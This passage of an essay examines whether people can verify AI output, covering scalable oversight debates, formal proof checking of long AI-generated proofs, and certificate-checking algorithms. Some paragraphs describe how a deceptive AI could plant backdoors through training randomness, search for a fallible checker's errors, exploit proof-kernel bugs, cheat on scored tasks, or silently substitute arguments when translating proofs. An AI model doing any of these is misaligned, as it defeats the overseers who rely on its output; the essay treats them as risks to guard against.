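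*AGI Ruin* itself suggests that a small output could achieve a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to replacing a complicated function in neural networks with max(*x*, 0), which made the networks work much better. The field took decades to adopt this change, but a programmer can test it by training one network with each function. However, it would be hard to tell the real textbook from a convincing fake written by a system that had reason to mislead its readers.

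An oracle that picks from a fixed list has a more basic problem, since somebody must already have written down a plan that would work. A ten-bit answer can pick out one plan from a list of 1,024, which could be extremely valuable if one is good and nobody knows which, but it can't help if none of them is good.

### The reply that checking is easier than producing

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) argues that no single act has to be pivotal. It says AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), by demonstrating the risks convincingly, and by using up opportunities that a dangerous system would otherwise exploit to grow. If he is right, many modest contributions could add up, and people could check each one separately. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to say people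 couldn't verify such contributions, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers little argument for this claim and says it isn't central to his own plans.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match that they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. Leike accepts that none of this proves that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he thinks it is strong evidence.

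His most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. In an experiment that tested the process, review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because both may miss the same mistake. Still, reviewers learn something about a paper in roughly a hundredth of the time it took to write.

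Leike's goal is also more modest than a pivotal act. He wants AI systems that speed up alignment research, and he would discard any of their work that people can't rigorously evaluate. That rule limits output without setting a page count. It also answers the common objection that some things are impossible to check in general. No procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, but an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can send back one they don't understand and ask for a clearer one, as long as a clearer one exists and they notice that they don't understand.

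Overseers can also use AI to help them check output. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described one model that writes a whole code base and a second that looks for bugs in it. The second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, and a person only has to confirm the failure. The code can be as long as necessary because only the bug reports have to be short. According to Leike's essay, critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in an earlier experiment on summaries.

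The weakness of this method is that the second model may report nothing either because there is nothing to find or because it missed something. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, can also give an overseer this kind of help. For sufficiently powerful systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also plan to use AI for oversight rather than rely on people alone.

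### Errors that are subtle or planted

Leike lists some exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Food supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers can't test them without a laboratory. He also warns that evaluation may be much harder when somebody has designed the work to deceive. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers were afraid to run code before checking it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

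In the comments under *AGI Ruin*, one reader argued that proofs are easier to verify than to write. The reply was that this argument breaks down if the checker is fallible and the prover can search hard enough. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one bad argument in a million. A prover that tries a billion bad arguments will find about a thousand that pass, and it has to submit only one.

A good reason for a very tight limit is that it can protect against the checker's mistakes. Only 1,024 ten-bit answers exist, so if those mistakes are scattered at random, the checker will probably not accept any wrong answer. A limit of one page gives no such protection, because it permits far more arguments than any prover could try. However, a ten-bit answer is too short to contain an argument.

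Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. AIs doing this research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments without intending any sabotage. Checking each result separately may not reveal the errors, because the results share assumptions. If ten findings each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten.

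Experiments support some of these worries. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six AI models on flawed chains of reasoning about images. Missing premises were harder for both to spot than contradictions or fabrications. This counts against a length limit, because leaving out a premise is an easy way to shorten an argument. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), one competition proof included a general claim that held at only one point. Human annotators noticed the mistake, but an AI verifier accepted the claim. The verifier was an open model with 36 billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist.

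Help from AI can also make people less careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. It made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A verdict is about as small as an output can be, so keeping the output small was not enough to make people use it well.

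*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models chains of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten of every eleven points. The figure depends on the model, but it suggests that an advantage in checking can disappear as the gap in ability grows.

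### What would decide it

Part of the disagreement is about how many errors an overseer can safely miss. A conference can accept some bad papers and let later researchers find the mistakes. If a single bad plan could kill everyone, an overseer who catches 99% of bad plans is not good enough. Christiano's view that no single output has to be pivotal is therefore at least as important to his reply as the claim that checking is easy.

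In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He worries more about conceptual research, where people can often do little except think about whether an argument is right. He hopes that AI can do much of the easily checked research first, and that this will lead to better ways of checking the rest.

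The first half of that hope has started to come true. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, a problem that can be scored automatically. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap in performance between the models. After five more days, agents running Claude had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) reports that a Claude model proposed a method that closed most of the safety gap between an early version of another model and its released version. Anthropic had to monitor the agents for cheating.

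These results fit Christiano's prediction that AI would help with alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. They are less relevant to Yudkowsky's objection, because every method received a score. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge, without an automatic score, how much the results apply to situations where the AI could do serious harm.

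Leike recommends an experiment that would help to settle how well people make such judgements. Researchers take real answers from a model, plant a subtle flaw in some of them, and show each evaluator either the original or the altered version. They count how often evaluators find the flaw, with and without help. The same design could compare short answers with long ones, or use stronger and stronger models to plant the flaws. If evaluators kept finding the flaws as the models improved, that would support Leike and Christiano, but if they found fewer and fewer, it would support Yudkowsky. The flaws would have to look natural. Otherwise, a member of Leike's audience objected, evaluators might notice the alteration without understanding what was wrong with the answer.

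It also matters how much work can be checked without a human judge. An overseer could accept only proofs that a program can check, so persuasive writing would not affect the verdict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this approach as unlikely to be effective, because there are almost no outputs people might want from a powerful AI that they know how to verify this way. It adds that the checking mechanism would probably have weaknesses of its own, especially if people still read the output.

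## The case for long proofs checked by a small program

Many people who build and use proof assistants want the kernel (the program that checks proofs) and the formal statement to be small enough for people to read, but would let the proof be as long as necessary. Nobody has to read the proof, and persuasive writing has no effect on a kernel, so it doesn't matter whether the prover is a colleague, a stranger or an AI model. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the Lean proof assistant, lists its small kernel among its main features, along with the option of exporting a proof so that other programs can check it.

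The idea fits a definition from about a hundred years ago. The mathematician David Hilbert, as Nesterov recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. For example, "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". The list can be any length, and nobody has to understand it. Nesterov doesn't know of any mathematician who ever submitted a paper written to this standard, but proof assistants have made it practical.

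Long proofs checked by a small program also change how mathematicians depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. It quotes de Moura, who compares a mathematician using Lean to a program manager. One person plans the proof, people around the world fill in the missing steps, and none of them has to take the others' work on trust.

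### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. The American mathematician Thomas Hales and his collaborator Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The full proof consists of a 300-page text and three computer programs (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*).

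The text reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. In a later version of the proof, each neighbour has a score based on the distance between its centre and the middle ball's. If the balls have radius 1, a neighbour that touches the middle ball is at distance 2 and scores 1. The score falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. Most of the remaining work is to show that the scores never add up to more than 12, which is the total in Kepler's arrangement, where every ball touches twelve others.

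One program lists every pattern that the neighbours could form in a counterexample. For each pattern, another program writes down the conditions that the distances and angles would have to meet, and shows that no distances and angles meet them all. The exact conditions are hard to solve, so the program replaces them with looser ones that are easier. For instance, the exact conditions might be that x is at least 2 and x + x² is at most 3. The program can replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the condition that y is at least 4. Then x + y is at least 6, so it can't be at most 3, and the case is impossible.

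The third program proves nearly a thousand inequalities that the rest of the argument uses. It calculates with ranges instead of rounded numbers. For example, it could replace π with the range from 3.14 to 3.15 and work out a range that must contain the answer. If that range is too wide to settle the inequality, the program divides the problem into smaller regions and tries again.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. In 2003 Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Hales writes that the referees became exhausted and quit. In 2005 the *Annals* published an article on the part of the proof that people had written by hand. The full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales first submitted it. The *Annals* editors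 adopted a policy under which "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line", although they would examine how the authors had guarded against errors.

Even 99% certainty in each theorem can leave a lot of doubt, because mathematicians build theorems on other theorems. If a result depended on 69 others, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 69 were right would be about half.

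### Flyspeck

Hales responded to the delay in January 2003 by announcing Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their account in 2017. The work took about 20 person-years and produced half a million lines, most of them for HOL Light, the proof assistant whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long.

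The formal statement is much shorter. It describes a packing by the centres of its balls, which have a radius of 1. For every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most this many centres:

πr³/√18 + cr²

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the fraction of the container they fill. This fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r. The second term allows for balls at the container's edge and shrinks to zero as the container grows. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, chose this wording to keep the statement simple. The statement counts the balls' centres, so a reader doesn't have to check a formal definition of volume. They also proved that their definitions of π, square roots and distance behave as expected.

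The formal proof has a text part and three computations, which took very different amounts of computing:

| Part of the proof | What the programs had to check | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The mathematical argument | About 5 hours |
| Patterns of neighbours | About 2 billion networks, to confirm a list of 18,762 | A few hours |
| Systems of simplified conditions | 43,078 | About 15 hours |
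| Inequalities | More than 23,000, after division into smaller regions | About 5,000 processor-hours |

Checking the inequalities took less than a week because 32 processor cores shared the work. A second team at Radboud University repeated the calculation on different computers and got the same results.

A limit on total length would have made this project harder. When Hales first rewrote the text for formal proof, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a different way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. The number of networks the enumeration covered rose from about 20 million to about 2 billion. The change was worthwhile for Hales because people had to write and understand the text, while computers did the calculations.

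The team corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the patterns. The bug had not affected the 1998 proof, but it had left two patterns out of an early draft of the new one. Because the team formalised a new proof, Hales and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the original was free of errors.

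The Flyspeck team checked the list of patterns in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and then translated the statement of the result by hand into another, HOL Light, which takes it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the whole project. Mark Adams, who audited the proof, advised auditors to assume malicious intent and not to reason about how unlikely an innocent mistake would be. That is also sensible advice for anyone who receives a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

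### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to the number mathematicians expect. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

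Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A person who read one line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all. The release came with a four-page announcement but no paper.

Alpöge wrote in the announcement that the argument was extremely long and that he expected others to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon. He and Claude had drafted a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. Theorem 1 in that draft began with an explanation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. He also said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

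Long formal proofs can therefore be useful to their own authors. Alpöge could be sure the argument worked without understanding all of it. Under a rule that allowed only proofs a person could read in full, he would have had to wait for a shorter version before anyone accepted the result.

Another proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day, this one written for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, and that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours. A single draft can't show how reliable readable proofs are in general. But mathematicians could establish in about a day that the 17-million-line proof was correct, whereas referees would probably have needed months or years to check even a sound 940-page paper.

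### How the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a blog post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post lists four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

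*Is the formal statement correct?* Alpöge used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so he could not choose convenient definitions. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined that statement carefully.

*Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and they all obtained the same exported proof. Compiling such a long proof can take a lot of computing power. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer. Buzzard had earlier been unable to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because his computer didn't have enough memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof of any length may be acceptable in principle,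 but checkers are not very independent if they have to borrow a computer from the prover.

A prover could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines of code so that a theorem with the right name meant something else. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs compared this file with the theorem Alpöge had proved and confirmed that the statements were the same.

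Lean's kernel and several independent ones checked the proof. They worked on an exported list of logical steps, which can't run code, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and the theorems relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

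Some of the slower checks were still running when the communities published their statement. Maier notes that by the morning of 22 November, Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately but had not finished a run over the complete exported proof. No check had rejected anything. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it, according to Rubinstein. The new version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary computer, so many more people can check it. But its theorem statements are unchanged, so someone who only wants to confirm what the proof establishes has as much to read as before.

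None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from AI models. On 22 November it was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. The complaint that Cohn and others made about OpenAI's manuscripts therefore applies here too.

### How far people can trust a kernel

Relying on a small program is risky if the program has bugs. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and a short burst of discoveries followed in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug when it couldn't find a real proof.

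Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent cheat this way unless somebody asked it to. He dismisses apparent counterexamples as publicity stunts. The false proofs that DeMillo and Lipton point to are still a problem for anyone who trusts a single kernel, because a bug is dangerous whoever finds it. But they are weaker evidence that models would choose to cheat.

One defence against a faulty kernel is to check the proof with several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages. By December 2026 Lean users could choose from 36. An ordinary programming mistake in one is unlikely to appear in exactly the same form in the others. But they all implement Lean's logic, so if that logic had a flaw, they could all accept the same false proof.

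Breitner wanted a checker that would rule out this possibility too. He first had Claude adapt an existing checker so that it justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each Lean expression stood for a set, and whenever the checker replaced one expression with another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made the checker too slow for practical use.

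He later built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People don't have to establish that the checker is reliable again each time they use it. Con-leche was new when Alpöge released his proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two checkers with such a guarantee, con-leche and con-ron.

The guarantee still depends on set theory being sound, on the computer working properly, and on some other program having checked the proof about con-leche, so some trust in software always remains. But the same few programs check every proof, so thousands of people have a reason to look for faults in them. By contrast, a specialist paper may have two or three referees, and knowing how careful they were doesn't help anyone judge the referees of the next paper.

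### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians proved that each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. According to Scientific American, a 350-page book about the proof gives only a short version of it.

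In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a forum for Lean users, one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

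The work exposed mistakes that human readers had missed, in some cases for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. But at 34 points, about one in every 440 pages, Axiom had to depart from the published argument in a noteworthy way. The most serious problem was in the published proof of a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved it another way, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

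People wrote the classification for other people to read, and the errors survived anyway, so readability was not enough. The main theorem still turned out to be correct, as DeMillo and Lipton would expect of a result that mathematicians have used and discussed for decades. New results from an AI system have no such history, so a formal proof is worth more for them than for the classification.

### What people still have to read

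Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. Buzzard gives an example of a wrong one in the Xena Project post. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean allows people to write down false statements. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a valid proof, which every kernel will accept.

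Some of OpenAI's October results have a related problem. By Buzzard's count, 290 of them came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, and Buzzard's impression was that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. But someone who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have believed that a kernel had checked the whole result.

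The same thing can happen with small collections of proofs. *The Footprint Moved*, by the website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. The formal proofs were sound, and six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

Checking a formal statement can take a few minutes or be a research project in itself, depending on how many of its definitions experts have already examined:

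| Claim | Length of the formal proof | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 500,000 lines | A short statement about counting points, and one translation between proof assistants |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines | A short statement that experts had already checked for Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
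| Hodge conjecture | No proof yet | More than 10,000 lines, for the statement alone |

The classification needs so many lines of definitions because most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Axiom's statement relies on an AI-written library for them. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were correct was that Axiom had managed to prove the theorem.

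That is better evidence than it may seem, because if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But the proof would not necessarily reveal an extra group that didn't belong on the list. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) independently builds fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves that they have the right sizes and are simple. If someone proved that these groups match Axiom's, a mistake in those fifteen would be much less likely.

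Well-checked definitions are valuable because later statements can reuse them. The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement only because people had already defined the zeta function in Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A faulty definition in a shared library could affect every statement that uses it.

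In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different problem: the formal proof may not match the written one. An AI model translating a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different argument without saying so. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true. But a mathematician who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that no kernel has checked.

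Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve. A mathematician can still read the translation of one particular statement and decide that it is correct, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Claims without a formal statement

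Most of what people want from AI systems is not a theorem. For example, a kernel cannot check whether a proposed plan is safe until somebody has defined "safe".

Software is the easiest case outside mathematics. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI model had rewritten zlib, a library for compressing data, in Lean. The model's version passed the usual tests, and the model then proved that it worked correctly for every possible input. Part of what "correctly" means is simple to write down. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. People can check that requirement without reading the code, however long it is.

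Some AI safety researchers want to check AI systems' actions in the world the same way. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. The system or its developer has to supply a proof that its actions meet the specification, or at least that the chance of violating it is below a set limit. A small program checks the proof. People have to judge the model and the specification, but the plan and the proof can be as long as necessary.

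An AI system might propose a new schedule for a city's water treatment works. The specification could be a single line requiring the amount of chlorine in the water to always stay between two limits. The proof would also need a model of the pumps, the pipes and the chemistry. Engineers could examine this model once and reuse it for every later schedule, much as mathematicians reuse the definitions in Mathlib. But if the model leaves out the possibility that a valve sticks, and one does, the water may be unsafe even though the proof is valid. People therefore have to test the model against the real waterworks.

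Both parts are much harder for a claim such as "this business plan will not weaken people's control over AI". Somebody would have to define control and model how employees, competitors and governments would react. The Hodge conjecture is a precise claim that experts have studied for decades, and its formal statement still needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A formal definition of a safe plan could be much longer, and readers would have no established mathematical meaning to compare it with. Unless researchers find a much simpler way to state such claims, overseers will have to judge most plans from arguments in ordinary language.

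## How proof certificates let a simple checker verify a huge search

A proof assistant can check almost any mathematical argument, but somebody has to write the argument in the assistant's language. For many narrower questions, the program that finds an answer can also return evidence for it, and a much simpler program can check that evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs of this kind. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a certificate, or witness, *w*. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

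### Seating guests at two tables

Suppose a host wants to seat 200 guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program answers "yes" or "no", and the host has to trust it. If a certifying program answers "yes", it also returns a seating plan, which the host can check against the list of quarrels. If it answers "no", it might return a chain of five quarrels from the list: Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dev, Dev with Eva, and Eva with Ana. Wherever Ana sits, Ben has to sit at the other table, so Cleo sits with Ana, Dev with Ben, and Eva with Ana. But Eva and Ana have quarrelled, so no plan can work.

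Mathematicians would draw the guests as points and the quarrels as lines between them. The five names form an odd cycle, which is a loop with an odd number of lines. If a drawing contains an odd cycle, nobody can colour its points with two colours so that every line joins different colours. To find an odd cycle, the program seats one guest, puts everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the other table, and repeats this for each newly seated guest. If two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table, the program traces the quarrels that determined their seats back to the first guest. Those two trails, joined by the quarrel between the two people, contain an odd cycle.

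The host has to understand why five quarrels in a loop rule out a plan, but not why every impossible guest list contains such a loop. More generally, the user needs to understand only why the check is sound, and can leave its completeness to the programmer. McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding as important as having a simple checker.

Mehlhorn, Näher and their coauthors knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. Mehlhorn and Näher adopted the approach after finding a bug in their own software for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. A certificate shows only that one particular answer is right, but this is usually all the user wants, and it is much easier to establish than that the program is always right.

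### Code that arrives with a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula applied the same idea to software from strangers. In his scheme, the person who will run the code publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of the computer's memory a program may read. The supplier sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the code what the supplier had to prove, then checks the proof. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the check will normally fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

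The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reports a system in which these, together with the logic for writing proofs, take up fewer than 2,700 lines. But "safe" means only that the code meets the policy. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that it uses memory properly and returns a whole number, so a function that always returned 0 would also pass.

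### Proving that a formula has no solution

The largest certificates come from SAT solvers, programs that try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, anyone can check them clause by clause. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has to supply a different kind of evidence.

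Clauses 1 to 4 below are a small unsatisfiable formula. Clauses 5 and 6 are the certificate.

| Number | Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* or *b* | Given |
| 2 | *a* or not *b* | Given |
| 3 | not *a* or *b* | Given |
| 4 | not *a* or not *b* | Given |
| 5 | *a* | If *a* were false, clause 1 would force *b* to be true and clause 2 would force it to be false |
| 6 | (empty) | Clause 5 makes *a* true, so clause 3 forces *b* to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false |

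The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Since it follows from the first four clauses, nothing can satisfy them either.

Both steps use the same rule. The checker assumes that the new clause is false. It then looks for a clause with only one alternative left, which must hold, and repeats this until some clause has no alternatives left. That contradiction means the new clause follows from the earlier ones. A person could try all four combinations of true and false for two variables, but nobody could try every combination for thousands. The rule for each step is the same in both cases.

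### From two lines to petabytes

DRAT, the standard format for these certificates, lists the new clauses in order. It also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory, and add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. Solvers use such additions for "without loss of generality" arguments.

A DRAT file doesn't say which earlier clauses justify a new one, so the checker has to search for them. One step can involve thousands of forced values, and a fast search needs intricate code. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced the LRAT format, which adds the missing references as hints. If 1 stands for *a* and 2 for *b*, the certificate in the table becomes:

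```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of *a*, and lists clauses 1 and 2 for the checker to use. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4. Each zero marks the end of a list.

With the hints, the checker only has to look up clauses and cross out alternatives. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives a complete checker in 25 lines of Python for GRIT, an earlier format with hints but without the second rule. A faster version checked 280 certificates in 14 minutes, whereas a leading DRAT checker needed about 30 hours. A slower program first had to add the hints, though some solvers now write them directly.

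A checker this simple is also much easier to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues proved LRAT checkers correct in two proof assistants, Coq and ACL2. Their theorem covers every possible certificate, including those with wrong or malicious hints. A bad hint may make the checker reject a certificate for an unsatisfiable formula, but it can't make the checker accept a certificate for a formula that has a solution.

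A simple checker can still accept false certificates if it has not been proved correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports false certificates that three unverified checkers accepted. One checker accepted an empty clause even when the hints led to no contradiction. Another read 010 as 8, because some programming languages treat a number with a leading zero as base eight.

Even a verified checker is reliable only for what its proof covers. Philipp altered a verified checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The altered program still passed formal verification, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp's system now covers the choice of message too.

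### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that no such split exists. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

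The first half of the result is easy to check from the two lists of numbers. The second half rules out 2^7,825 possible divisions, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. Each triple produces two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of these numbers to be in the first group, and the other requires at least one to be in the second.

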